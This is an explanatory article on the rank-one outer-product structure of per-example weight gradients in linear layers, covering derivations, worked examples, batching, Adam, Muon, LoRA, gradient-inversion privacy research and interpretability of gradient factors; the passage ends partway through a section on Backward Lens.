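# The rank-one structure of per-example weight gradients in linear layers, and what it lets us read from weight updates

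## Why is the weight gradient from one input an outer product?

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The output depends on many adjustable values called weights, most of which sit in matrices. During training, a program feeds examples to the network, compares each output with the desired one and changes the weights slightly to shrink the difference. When the network learns from a single example, the change to each matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row of numbers. The row is the vector that entered that part of the network, and the column measures the error in the vector that came out.

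Programmers use this structure to save memory and computing time. It also interests people who study what networks learn, because it gives them fewer numbers to interpret. Some large models have weight matrices with about ten thousand rows and ten thousand columns. The gradient for such a matrix has a hundred million entries, too many to interpret one by one, but the two vectors that produce it have only about ten thousand entries each.

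### Layers, losses and gradients

A linear layer multiplies its input vector x, the input activation, by a weight matrix W to give an output vector z = Wx. Written out, output i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ,

so the weight Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from input j to output i. Usually the layer also adds a fixed vector b, the bias. An activation function then bends the result before it reaches the next layer. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone.

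The loss L is a number that measures how far the network's final output is from the target. The derivative ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ is the rate at which L rises as the weight Wᵢⱼ increases and everything else stays fixed. These derivatives form the gradient G, a matrix of the same shape as W. Gradient descent replaces W with W − ηG, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. Here, G is always a per-example gradient, which comes from one training example before any averaging.

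The dot product of two vectors x and x′, written x·x′, is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is zero when the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). The outer product of δand x, written δxᵀ, is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢxⱼ. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x, and every column is a multiple of δ.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that sum to it. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) has rank two because neither row is a multiple of the other. Every matrix also has a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes it as a weighted sum of outer products of unit-length vectors. The left vectors are mutually orthogonal, and so are the right vectors. The positive weights are the singular values, and their number equals the rank. The SVD of the example matrix pairs the column (1, 0) with the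 row (1, 0, 1)/√2 at weight √2, and the column (0, 1) with the row (0, 1, 0) at weight 1.

### The derivation

Take a single weight Wᵢⱼ. It appears in one place in the layer's arithmetic, where it multiplies xⱼ and contributes the result to zᵢ. Raising it by a small amount ε therefore raises zᵢ by εxⱼ and leaves every other output alone. Let δᵢ = ∂L/∂zᵢ be the rate at which the loss changes as zᵢ changes. The chain rule then gives

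∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = Σₖ (∂L/∂zₖ)(∂zₖ/∂Wᵢⱼ) = δᵢxⱼ,

because every term with k ≠ i is zero. But δᵢxⱼ is exactly the entry in row i and column j of an outer product, so

G = δxᵀ.

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proves the identity this way. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) summarizes the pattern as "gradient = error × input". Papers that write vectors as rows, with z = xW, get the transposed form xᵀδ. The gradient has rank one, whatever the size of the matrix, unless either factor is the zero vector, in which case the gradient is zero and has rank zero.

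The argument holds for any network depth, activation function or loss, since these all go into δ. It requires the loss to depend on W only through z, a condition Goodfellow (2015) states explicitly in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*. A penalty on the size of the weights violates this condition because it adds a term to the gradient that doesn't depend on x or δ. The network must also use each weight only once per example. A language model applies the same W to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a sentence, so its gradient for that sentence is a sum of outer products, one per token.

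It remains to find δ. For the last layer it follows directly from the loss: if L is half the squared distance between z and a target t, then δ = z − t. In an earlier layer, zᵢ reaches the loss by a longer route. The activation function f turns it into f(zᵢ), which then feeds every output of the next layer. Adding up those routes gives

δ = f′(z) ⊙ (W_nextᵀ δ_next),

where W_next and δ_next belong to the next layer, f′ is the slope of f, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The next layer's errors return through the connections that carried the signal forward, each in proportion to the strength of its connection, and the slope of the activation function then scales the total. Backpropagation is the procedure that applies this rule from the last layer to the first, and δ is the backpropagated error.

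Backpropagation takes little computation because it reuses the errors it has already computed for later layers. *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (Alasmary, 2026) works through a small network with hidden layers of five and four units and an output layer of three. A weight in the first layer affects the loss along twelve paths, but the rule needs only four terms, one for each unit in the second hidden layer, because each unit's error already includes its effects through the output layer.

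The forward pass computes x without using the target, while the backward pass computes δ, which depends on the target and on all the later layers. If the same input appears twice with different targets and the weights have not changed in between, the two gradients at a given layer share x and differ only in δ.

### A worked example

Let W have rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and let the input be x = (1, 2, 0). There is no bias, and the layer is the last in its network. Its output is z = (1, 2). Suppose the target is (2, 0) and the loss is half the squared error. The first output is too low by 1 and the second too high by 2, so

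δ = z − t = (−1, 2),

and the loss is ½(1 + 4) = 2.5. The outer product of δ and x is a matrix G with rows (−1, −2, 0) and (2, 4, 0).

The second row is a multiple of the first (−2 times it), as rank one requires. The third column is zero because the third input was zero, so the two weights in that column could not have affected this output, whatever their values. We can check the entry in row 1, column 2, which is −2, by raising the corresponding weight from 0 to 0.01. The first output rises from 1 to 1.02 and the loss falls from 2.5 to 2.4802. This fall of 0.0198 is close to the 0.02 expected from the gradient.

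If there were an earlier layer, the error it received would start from Wᵀδ = (−1, 2, −1). The third entry is nonzero even though the third column of G is zero. The weights out of the third input had no effect on this example, but changing that input would have changed the loss.

### How one step changes the response to other inputs

After a step of gradient descent the weight matrix is W − ηδxᵀ. Now let some other vector x′ enter the layer. Its output is

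(W − ηδxᵀ)x′ = Wx′ − ηδ(x·x′).

So the output moves by −ηδ(x·x′). Because the dot product is a single number, a step on one example can move the layer's output only along the line of δ, whatever the new input is. The new input determines how far the output moves along that line and in which direction.

With η = 0.1, the step in the example changes the rows of W to (1.1, 0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 0.6, 0). The effect on several inputs is as follows.

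| Input x′ | x·x′ | Output before | Shift | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 5 | (1, 2) | (0.5, −1) | (1.5, 1) |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | (0.2, −0.4) | (1.2, 0.6) |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (2, −1, 0) | 0 | (2, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |
| (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.1, 0.2) | (−1.1, 0.2) |

The output for the original input moves halfway to its target. The dot product of x with itself is the squared length ‖x‖² = 5, so rerunning the layer on x shifts the output by −η‖x‖²δ. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) also derives this result for the layers of a language model. A learning rate of 0.2 would have hit the target exactly, and anything above 0.4 would have left the output further from the target than it began.

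The input (0, 1, 1) shares one active entry with x, so its output receives a smaller multiple of the same correction. An input keeps its old output if its dot product with x is zero. This is true of (0, 0, 1), which shares no active entries with x, and also of (2, −1, 0), which is active in the same two places as x but orthogonal to it. The input in the last row has a negative dot product with x, so its output moves in the opposite direction. This cannot happen when both vectors are ReLU outputs, because neither has negative entries.

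The input activation x determines which inputs the update affects and how strongly. Their outputs change in the direction of −δ, the negative of the backpropagated error, because gradient descent moves against the gradient.

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace this rule to 1964 work by Aizerman and colleagues on the perceptron, an early single-layer network. If we apply the rule to every step of training, a layer's output equals the output of its initial weights plus the sum of all past error signals, each scaled in proportion to the dot product between the present input and the input at that step. Irie and colleagues therefore call the earlier inputs keys and the error signals values. An input orthogonal to every input the layer received during training would get the same output as before training.

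If the layer has a bias, the update changes that too, which adds −ηδ to the layer's output for every input. The total shift becomes −ηδ(x·x′ + 1), so the output changes even for an input orthogonal to x. Training also normally changes all the layers at once. The formula is exact for a given x′ arriving at the layer, but updates to earlier layers change x′ itself, and later layers transform the shift before it reaches the network's output.

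Whether a shift helps another example depends on what that example needed. To first order in η, a step on one example in a single layer changes the loss on another by

−η(x·x′)(δ·δ′),

where δ′ is the second example's own error. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) derives this product for one layer of a model named Octo-Small. The bracketed product is the inner product of the two gradients, meaning the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it splits into a comparison of inputs and a comparison of errors. Suppose (0, 1, 1) has the target (1, 0). Its error before the step is (0, 1), the formula predicts a fall in loss of 0.4, and the actual fall is 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2. Change the target to (1, 2) and the error becomes (0, −1). The same step now raises the loss, by 0.5 against a predicted 0.4. The similarity of two inputs makes interference between them possible, and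 it takes the errors to tell whether the interference is welcome.

### What the matrix leaves open

Someone who has G but not its factors can recover them only up to a shared multiplier. For any nonzero number c,

(cδ)(x/c)ᵀ = δxᵀ.

In the example, the pair (−1, 2) and (1, 2, 0) gives the same matrix as the pair (−2, 4) and (0.5, 1, 0), and as the pair (1, −2) and (−1, −2, 0), which flips both signs. An SVD does not determine which pair produced the matrix, because it returns only one nonzero singular value, 5, and unit vectors along δ and x whose joint sign is arbitrary.

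The choice of c doesn't affect predictions of what an update does to a known input x′, because the product δ(x·x′) is the same for every c. It does matter when a researcher interprets one factor alone. With the wrong sign for δ, a direction that the update promotes looks like one that it suppresses. Outside knowledge can sometimes fix the sign. For instance, if x came out of a ReLU, none of its entries is negative, so only one of the two signs is possible, though the scale remains unknown.

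The bias removes the ambiguity entirely. Raising bᵢ by ε raises zᵢ by ε, so ∂L/∂bᵢ = δᵢ: the bias gradient is δ itself, with the right length and sign. Dividing any row of G by the matching entry of the bias gradient then returns x,

xⱼ = Gᵢⱼ / (∂L/∂bᵢ),

as long as that entry is not zero. In the example, the first row divided by −1 and the second divided by 2 both give (1, 2, 0).

*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) uses this arithmetic to show a privacy risk in federated learning, where users keep their data on their own devices and send a central server only the gradients. The paper proves that if a network begins with fully connected layers (linear layers in which every input feeds every output), and one of them has a bias, the server can reconstruct a single input exactly. The server recovers one layer's input, uses the known weights to carry the error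 back to the layer before, and repeats. The proof requires at least one nonzero error entry at each layer. An example that the network already fits perfectly has δ = 0 and contributes nothing to the gradient. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) attributes the closed-form solution to the absence of weight sharing, the same condition that makes the gradient a single outer product.

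### Norms and other per-example statistics

The length of a gradient is often useful by itself, as a measure of how strongly one example pulls on the weights. For a matrix, the usual measure is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For an outer product that sum factorises:

‖G‖² = Σᵢⱼ δᵢ²xⱼ² = ‖δ‖²‖x‖².

The norm of G is therefore the product of the norms of δ and x. In the example, both vectors have norm √5, and the squared entries of G add up to 25, so its norm is 5.

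Standard training software processes examples in batches and returns only the total or average gradient. Goodfellow used the identity to find each example's gradient norm without running backpropagation again on one example at a time. With m examples, n layers and p units per layer, those extra runs would take on the order of mnp² operations, about as many as the original computation. The original run has already produced every x and every δ, so the norms need only about mnp more operations. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means squaring 2,000 numbers per example instead of computing a million gradient entries. Adding an example's squared norms over the layers and taking the square root gives the norm of its whole gradient.

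One use Goodfellow had in mind was importance sampling, where training draws examples with large gradients more often. Another was to cap each example's influence. Multiplying δ by a constant multiplies G by the same constant, so a program can shrink δ for any example whose gradient is too large and then repeat only the last step of backpropagation. Differentially private training relies on this kind of clipping to limit how much a model can depend on any one person's data.

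The method covers only fully connected layers. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rochette, Manoel and Tramel, 2019) extends the underlying calculation to the convolutional layers of image models. On 20 batches of 16 images with AlexNet, an image classifier, processing the images one at a time took 30.2 seconds and the paper's method took 2.0 seconds. Ordinary training without per-example gradients took 0.75 seconds. On the larger VGG16, running parallel copies of the model with shared weights was somewhat faster than the paper's method.

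Current tools can compute much more than the norms of per-example gradients. Roulet and Agarwala (2026), in *Per-example Gradients*, point out that the software usually sums over the examples in the last operation of the gradient computation. They edit the program's list of operations to apply another function to each example's gradient just before that sum. When the gradient is an outer product, this can take almost no extra computation. For instance, squaring every entry of δxᵀ gives the outer product of the squared δ and the squared x, so the program never has to build the individual matrices. Taking the sign of every entry works the same way.

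Their simpler option is vmap, a function in the programming library JAX that runs a computation over many examples in parallel. They used it to replace the squared average gradient in the optimizer Adam with the average of the squared per-example gradients. On a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) with 1.2 billion parameters, peak memory hardly changed, because training must already store the activations for every token, and these take more memory than one gradient matrix per example once the sequence is longer than the layer is wide. On three transformer tasks from a standard benchmark, the extra time and memory were modest. On four tasks, mostly with other architectures, memory at most doubled, but some ran much more slowly.

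The squaring shortcut doesn't work for transformers, however. The gradient for one sequence is a sum of outer products, one per token, and the square of a sum is not the sum of the squares, so the program has to add up the outer products before squaring.

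## What happens to the two factors when gradients are summed or passed through an optimizer?

In practice, a gradient is rarely a single outer product. A language model processes many tokens at once, training averages the gradients of many texts, and an optimizer such as Adam transforms the average before updating the weights. Only some of these operations leave the original vectors δ and x recoverable.

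### One outer product per token

A text of n tokens sends n inputs through the same matrix W, so its gradient is a sum of n outer products,

G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ = DXᵀ,

where D has the errors as its columns and X has the inputs. Katz and colleagues state the consequence as a lemma: the rank of G is at most n. It falls below n exactly when some of the inputs, or some of the errors, are linear combinations of the others.

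GPT-2 Medium splits the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" into six tokens. Each matrix in the model's feed-forward layers has about 4.2 million entries (4,096 by 1,024), but its gradient for this prompt is fully determined by six pairs of vectors, which contain about 31,000 numbers in total.

To test the lemma, Katz and colleagues took 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements paired with false replacement answers. They ran one backward pass per prompt on GPT-2 and Llama 2-7B, without batching or Adam. In every feed-forward layer but the last, the gradient's rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5% of the time. Once in a few dozen examples, it was one or two lower. Repeated words do not explain these cases, because the model's position information gives each occurrence of a word its own input activation.

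In the last layer the rank was always one, because the loss in this experiment depended only on the model's prediction after the final token. An earlier token can influence that prediction only through attention, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones. In each block of these models the feed-forward layer comes after attention, so the last block's feed-forward outputs for earlier tokens cannot affect the loss. Their errors are zero, and only the final token's term is left in the gradient. Ordinary language-model training scores the prediction at every position, so the last layer's gradient has a term for every token.

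Even a very small term counts fully towards the rank. When Katz and colleagues edited the Messi prompt towards the answer "Paris", the errors at one middle layer had norm 0.165 for the tokens "Messi" and "for", and between 0.026 and 0.067 for the other four. A gradient of rank six can therefore be close to a matrix of much lower rank.

### Why a sum does not reveal its terms

For one input, the matrix determines δ and x up to a scale factor that can be moved from one to the other. For two or more inputs, many different sets of vectors can give the same sum. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), is the outer product of (1, 0) with itself plus the outer product of (0, 1) with itself. Any other pair of orthogonal unit vectors gives the same sum, so there are infinitely many decompositions. The vectors don't have to be orthogonal either. The column (1, 0) times the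 row (1, −1), plus the column (1, 1) times the row (0, 1), is also the identity.

In general, for any invertible n×n matrix Q,

DXᵀ = (DQ)(Q⁻¹Xᵀ).

With one token, Q is the single unknown number c from the previous section. With six tokens it has 36 unknown entries.

An SVD picks out one decomposition, in which the vectors on each side are orthogonal, but real inputs are seldom orthogonal. Suppose two tokens have inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), with errors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their summed gradient has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The SVD returns input-side vectors of about (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85), with singular values of about 1.62 and 0.62. The first vector is a blend of the two inputs. The second is a weighted difference between them that resembles neither, so it would be wrong to interpret it as an input to the layer.

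The matrix G still determines the space the inputs span, as long as the errors are linearly independent. An attacker can use this to check a guessed input, because every real input must be a linear combination of the rows of G. *SPEAR++* (2025) describes earlier attacks on federated learning that use the gradient's low rank in this way to discard wrong text fragments from a finite list of possibilities.

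### Recovering the terms from zeros in δ

Without a list of candidates, an attacker needs some other fact about the factors to find the inputs themselves. In layers followed by ReLU, the attacker can use the sparsity of each δ. ReLU's slope is zero wherever the layer's output is negative, so about half the entries of each δ are exactly zero.

*SPEAR++* uses these zeros to identify Q. The attack starts with an SVD, which gives a factorization G = LR. If the inputs and the errors are each linearly independent, exactly one invertible Q satisfies D = LQ and Xᵀ = Q⁻¹R. For this Q, each column of LQ is a true error vector, and about half its entries are zero. A mixture of two error vectors is usually zero only where both are zero, or about a quarter of the positions if the zeros fall independently. The true errors are therefore the sparsest nonzero combinations of L's columns.

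The algorithm starts from a random unit vector q and adjusts it to minimize the sum of the absolute values in Lq, which tends to produce zeros. It repeats this from up to a million starting points and keeps the sparse results. This is a form of dictionary learning, which researchers also apply to gradients from many documents. The attacker knows the layer's weights, so they can check a solution by running the recovered inputs through the layer and seeing whether the outputs are negative where the errors are zero. The bias gradient, which equals the sum of all the errors, determines the lengths of the vectors. Only the order of the examples, which the attacker doesn't need, remains unknown.

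The tests used small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and the first layer of a ReLU network. The table gives the share of batches that the attack reconstructed almost perfectly.

| Neurons in the layer | Images in the batch | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

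A different search procedure raised the last figure to 77%. The original SPEAR attack, whose running time grows exponentially with batch size, was already too slow for batches of 24 images.

Recovery depends on having many more neurons than examples, and on ReLU's slope being exactly zero for negative inputs. Many language models use smoother activation functions with slopes that are rarely exactly zero, so this method doesn't work for them.

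### Batches, momentum and repeated steps

Averaging over a batch adds more terms to the sum. *Bi-Phase Training* (Gurung and Campbell, 2026) states that if each of N examples sends one input through the layer, the average gradient has rank at most N. For text, the number of terms is the total number of tokens, so a batch of 100 texts with 1,000 tokens each gives 100,000 terms. Even a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns can only have rank up to 10,000, so the bound doesn't restrict its rank any further.

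Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running total,

Mₜ = βMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ = Gₜ + βGₜ₋₁ + β²Gₜ₋₂ + …,

where β is a number slightly below one. The update at step t therefore contains outer products from every earlier batch, with weights that fade over time, and its rank can be as high as tN. The same bound holds for the total change in the weights after t steps of plain gradient descent.

In practice the rank can climb quickly. Gurung and Campbell trained a three-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10 using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a fresh batch at each step, and measured the rank of the total change in its second-layer weights. After one step, the rank followed the batch size. With batches of 16, the change reached full rank within a few steps.

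More steps do not always mean a higher rank, however. Suppose a program trains one matrix on a single text and freezes the rest of the network. The inputs to that matrix come from frozen layers, so they are the same at every step and only the errors change. After any number of plain gradient steps the total change is

ΔW = −η Σₜ (sum of token t's errors over all steps) xₜᵀ,

which still has rank at most n. With a single input it is one outer product, and x is intact. Momentum does not affect this argument. Weight decay does, because it subtracts a multiple of W itself, which usually has full rank.

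The inputs to a network's first layer also stay the same when every layer is training, because they are the data. This helps explain another result in *SPEAR++*, where the attack worked on updates that a user had built up over 15 passes through 150 images, in batches of 30. It recovered 92% of these sets of images, by a looser standard that accepts good but imperfect copies.

### Adam

Adam rescales every entry of the gradient separately. It keeps a running average M of the gradients and a running average V of their squared entries. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) sets out the update, which first corrects both averages for having started at zero, giving M′ and V′, and then changes each weight by

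−η M′ᵢⱼ / (√V′ᵢⱼ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At the first step M′ is just G, and V′ holds the squares of its entries. If we ignore ε, each entry of G is divided by its own absolute value, which leaves only its sign. The sign of a product is the product of the signs, so for a single outer product

sign(δxᵀ) = sign(δ) sign(x)ᵀ.

The first Adam step on one input therefore still has rank one, but its factors are no longer δ and x. In the worked example of the previous section, δ = (−1, 2) and x = (1, 2, 0) become (−1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The second output's error was twice the first's in magnitude, but the Adam step changes both outputs by the same amount. The input (2, −1, 0) is orthogonal to x, so a gradient step does not change its output, but its dot product with (1, 1, 0) is 1, so the Adam step does.

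Taking the sign of each entry in a sum of outer products can raise the matrix's rank to the maximum. For example, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is i − j + ½ is the sum of two outer products, since i depends only on the row and −j + ½ only on the column. In the 3×3 case, its rows are (0.5, −0.5, −1.5), (1.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (2.5, 1.5, 0.5). The signs have rows (1, −1, −1), (1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1), and no row is a linear combination of the others. If a 1,000×1,000 gradient has this form, one Adam step turns the rank-two gradient into a rank-1,000 update.

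The bound also fails at later steps when each batch contains a single input and that input changes from step to step. M′ and V′ are then sums of outer products, but the square root of a sum does not split into a row part and a column part. If every step uses the same input x, however, M′ᵢⱼ is xⱼ times an average of past errors, and √V′ᵢⱼ is |xⱼ| times another quantity that depends only on i. Their ratio is again an outer product, with sign(x) on the input side. The constant ε makes all of these statements approximate, mainly for entries of G that are not much larger than ε.

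Measurements support this. In Gurung and Campbell's network, Adam's update had high rank after one step across the batch sizes they tried. In a synthetic test, Li, Ju and Voigt (*Train High, Ship Low*, 2026) fed rank-one gradients to AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. The best rank-one approximation of the resulting update captured only 20–40% of it.

Li and colleagues wanted to reduce the data that machines exchange while training a model together. Their system sends a compressed gradient and has every machine run the optimizer on it, instead of sending a compressed update. On a logic-puzzle task, the model trained without compression solved 83.2% of problems within four attempts. Compressing the update to rank one lowered this to 75.4%, and a standard rank-one compression of the gradient lowered it to 78.8%. Their method, which divides the same amount of data unevenly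 among the matrices, reached 81.6%. At rank two, compressing the update worked as well as the standard compression of the gradient, so the standard method had an advantage only at rank one.

Adam's results also depend on the coordinates in which a model stores its weights. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, considers models that store a matrix as a product UVᵀ. Rotating U and V together changes neither the product nor the loss. If the starting U and V are rotated this way, gradient descent finds the same solution, rotated, but Adam finds a different one. Starting near zero, gradient descent tends towards low-rank solutions in such problems, while Adam does not. In transformers, Singh found that Adam learned attention updates of higher rank.

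None of this changes the factors of the gradient itself. As Katz and colleagues point out, the errors from the backward pass are the same whichever optimizer comes afterwards. A researcher who controls the training run can record δ and x before Adam acts on their product, but this is impossible with only the weights from before and after training.

### Muon

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a post about computing Muon's updates faster, it is becoming the usual choice for leading language models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5. Muon replaces the momentum matrix, whose SVD is M = USVᵀ, with UVᵀ, which sets every nonzero singular value to one. In practice, it approximates UVᵀ with a short series of matrix multiplications.

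For a single outer product, this gives

δxᵀ / (‖δ‖‖x‖),

so the directions of δ and x survive and only the size of the step changes. An input orthogonal to x keeps its old output, as it does under gradient descent. For a sum, exact Muon preserves the rank and the spaces that the inputs and errors span, but it discards the relative sizes of the components. A component a hundred times weaker than the strongest one ends up equal to it. Ranking the directions in a Muon update by their singular values therefore tells a researcher little about which of them mattered most to the loss.

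This equalizing may be one reason Muon works well. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) analyses a single matrix that must return a stored value for each of many keys, some much more common than others. The common keys contribute the largest terms to the gradient. With a large enough batch, one step of Muon stores roughly d times as many key-value pairs as one step of SGD, where d is the length of the vectors.

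### Gradients and updates as evidence about features

Xu (2026) argues in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* that weight updates are the wrong place to look for learned features, because optimizers distort the gradient. The experiments used small transformers that learned arithmetic modulo 97. In this task, accuracy on unseen problems jumps long after the model has fitted its training data.

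Xu flattened all the attention weights into one long vector, stacked 20 successive AdamW updates, and used an SVD to find their three main directions. Xu did the same with 20 successive gradients, then nudged the weights along each direction and measured the effect on a set of vectors called centroids, which served as a probe for features. A centroid describes how the model's score for the correct answer responds to changes in the embedded input.

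For addition, moving along the update directions changed the centroids up to 9 times as much as moving in a random direction. For three other operations, it changed them 3 to 4 times as much. Moving along the gradient directions changed them 121 to 220 times as much as a random direction, averaged over three runs. In a model that learned all four operations at once, the update directions had no more effect than random ones, while gradients computed separately for each operation had 20 to 45 times the effect. Xu attributes the difference between updates and gradients to momentum, Adam's rescaling, weight decay and the mixing of competing tasks.

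The comparison partly favours gradients because the weight gradient and the centroids come from the same derivatives of the network, so a step along the gradient is almost bound to change the centroids. Xu acknowledges this, and reports that the raw gradient at a single moment scored 648 and that averaging over longer windows lowered the score. The results for the four-task model are better evidence, because the update directions failed completely on that model.

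In a further experiment, confining the attention gradients to the three dimensions Xu had identified made the jump in accuracy come about 2.3 times sooner, but three random dimensions worked just as well. Removing the identified directions did not delay learning, so they indicate where features are forming but are not necessary for it. They are also directions in the space of all attention weights, which means they do not separate into a δ and an x for any one matrix.

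### LoRA

Fine-tuning often restricts the form of the update in advance. LoRA, a widely used method, freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, so that

W = W₀ + αBA,

where α is a fixed scale and r is small. The layer's output is z = W₀x + αB(Ax), which makes A and B linear layers in their own right. The input to B is Ax, and the error at its output is αδ. The input to A is x, and the error at its output is αBᵀδ. For one input the gradients are therefore

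∂L/∂B = αδ(Ax)ᵀ and ∂L/∂A = α(Bᵀδ)xᵀ.

The gradients of B and A are both outer products. The gradient of B contains all of δ but only r numbers about the input, while the gradient of A contains all of x but only r numbers about the error. Anyone with both gradients can therefore recover the directions of δ and x, provided neither gradient is zero.

LoRA training usually starts with B at zero and A random. The gradient of A is then zero, and the first gradient step changes only B. The resulting change in the full matrix is

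ΔW = −ηα²δ(AᵀAx)ᵀ.

The output still moves along δ, but AᵀAx replaces x as the vector that determines which inputs the update affects. When r = 1, AᵀAx is a multiple of A's single row, whatever x is. For example, if that row is (1, 0, 1) and x = (1, 2, 0) as before, then AᵀAx = (1, 0, 1). The update now changes the output for the input (0, 0, 1), which the ordinary gradient step did not.

A finished LoRA update has rank at most r, regardless of the optimizer or the number of training examples. LoRA imposes this limit by construction, so the update's low rank is not evidence that the model learned only a few things.

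### When many examples still give a low rank

The average gradient over a large batch can also have low rank without any such restriction, if the inputs or the errors share a few directions. Baker, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Rank Learning by Design*, show how a network's shape can cause this. Suppose a network has no activation functions and one of its hidden layers has only 16 neurons. The inputs to every later layer then lie in a space of at most 16 dimensions, and so do the errors at every earlier layer, because they all pass through that hidden layer. The gradient of every weight matrix therefore has rank at most 16, for any batch size. Baker and colleagues confirmed this in a three-layer network whose other layers were 128 wide. A small number of outputs has the same effect, so no weight matrix in a linear classifier with ten classes can have a gradient of rank above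 ten.

Activation functions loosen this limit because their slopes differ between examples. In a network with a two-neuron bottleneck, ReLU restored some but not all of the lost rank. Reusing weights can also raise the rank. A recurrent network applies the same matrices at every step of a sequence, and each step can add its own directions, so 50 steps through a two-neuron bottleneck can give a rank of up to 100.

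More often the rank of an average gradient is high but a few singular values stand far above the rest. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, explain where these large values come from in networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The error at the hidden layer for example i is, up to a constant,

δᵢ = rᵢ a ⊙ f′(Wxᵢ),

where a holds the output weights and rᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. For squared error, rᵢ is proportional to the prediction minus the target. If the slopes f′(Wxᵢ) were the same for every example, all the errors would be multiples of one vector, and the whole sum would collapse into a single outer product. On its input side would be Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ, the sum of the inputs weighted by how wrong the network was on each.

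The slopes do vary, and if the data have one dominant direction q, this variation adds a second large component to the gradient. Every input then contains some multiple of q, so the parts of the outer products along q share an input factor and add up to another outer product with q on its input side. Sonthalia and colleagues prove, under assumptions about random data and for smooth activation functions, that the gradient is close to rank one when q is weak and close to rank two when q is moderately strong. When q is very strong, the gradient is again close to rank one, but with q on its input side.

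Real images show both patterns. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has a strong dominant direction, and the leading part of the gradient follows it. Adding noise to the images weakened that part and made the part that depends on the network's mistakes more prominent. On CIFAR-10 images that a pretrained network had converted into vectors, the part that depends on mistakes was already larger. The largest direction in an averaged gradient may therefore reflect either what the network still gets wrong or how the data vary.

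### When the average gradient is zero

Averaging can also remove the gradient entirely. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) study a network with two linear layers, F₂F₁x, that has to copy its input x. The training targets are x + e, where e is random noise with mean zero. Any pair of matrices with F₂F₁ = I is a perfect solution, and the population gradient (the average over all possible data) is zero at every such pair.

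The gradients for individual examples are not zero, because the network's error on each one is the noise. With squared error as the loss, they are

−2(F₂ᵀe)xᵀ for the first layer and −2e(F₁x)ᵀ for the second.

Each per-example gradient is an outer product of a noise factor and an input factor. These gradients average to zero because the noise is independent of the input, but they still have a lasting effect because training takes finite steps on small batches. To a first approximation, SGD behaves as if the loss contained an extra penalty proportional to the average squared norm of the batch gradient. It therefore drifts towards the perfect solutions with the smallest per-example gradients.

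When x and e are single numbers of variance one, F₁ and F₂ are single weights, and the average squared norm is 4(F₁² + F₂²). Along the curve F₁F₂ = 1, it equals 17 at F₁ = 2 and F₂ = ½, and reaches its minimum of 8 where both weights are 1 or both are −1. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, SGD quickly reached this curve and then moved along it to one of those two points. In higher dimensions, with noise stronger in some directions than in others, the theory predicts that the first layer's singular values will be the fourth roots of the noise variances, and the trained networks matched this closely. The noise in the targets shaped the weights even though it contributed nothing to the average gradient.

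## What do the two factors say when they are translated into words?

For a single token and layer, x and δ are each a list of a thousand or more numbers. A language model's last matrix can partly translate these lists into words, because it converts an internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Backward Lens* (Katz et al., EMNLP 2024) applies that matrix to the factors of the gradient.

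### Which factors fit the vocabulary

A transformer keeps a running vector h for each token, known as the residual stream, and each block adds to it twice. Attention adds information from earlier tokens. Then, if we leave out normalisation and biases, the feed-forward layer adds

W₂ f(W₁h),

where f is an activation function. In GPT-2 Medium, h has 1,024 entries. W₁ expands it to 4,096 numbers, one for each neuron in the layer, and W₂ turns those back into a vector of 1,024. Row j of W₁ determines which inputs activate neuron j, and column j of W₂ is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream when it is active.

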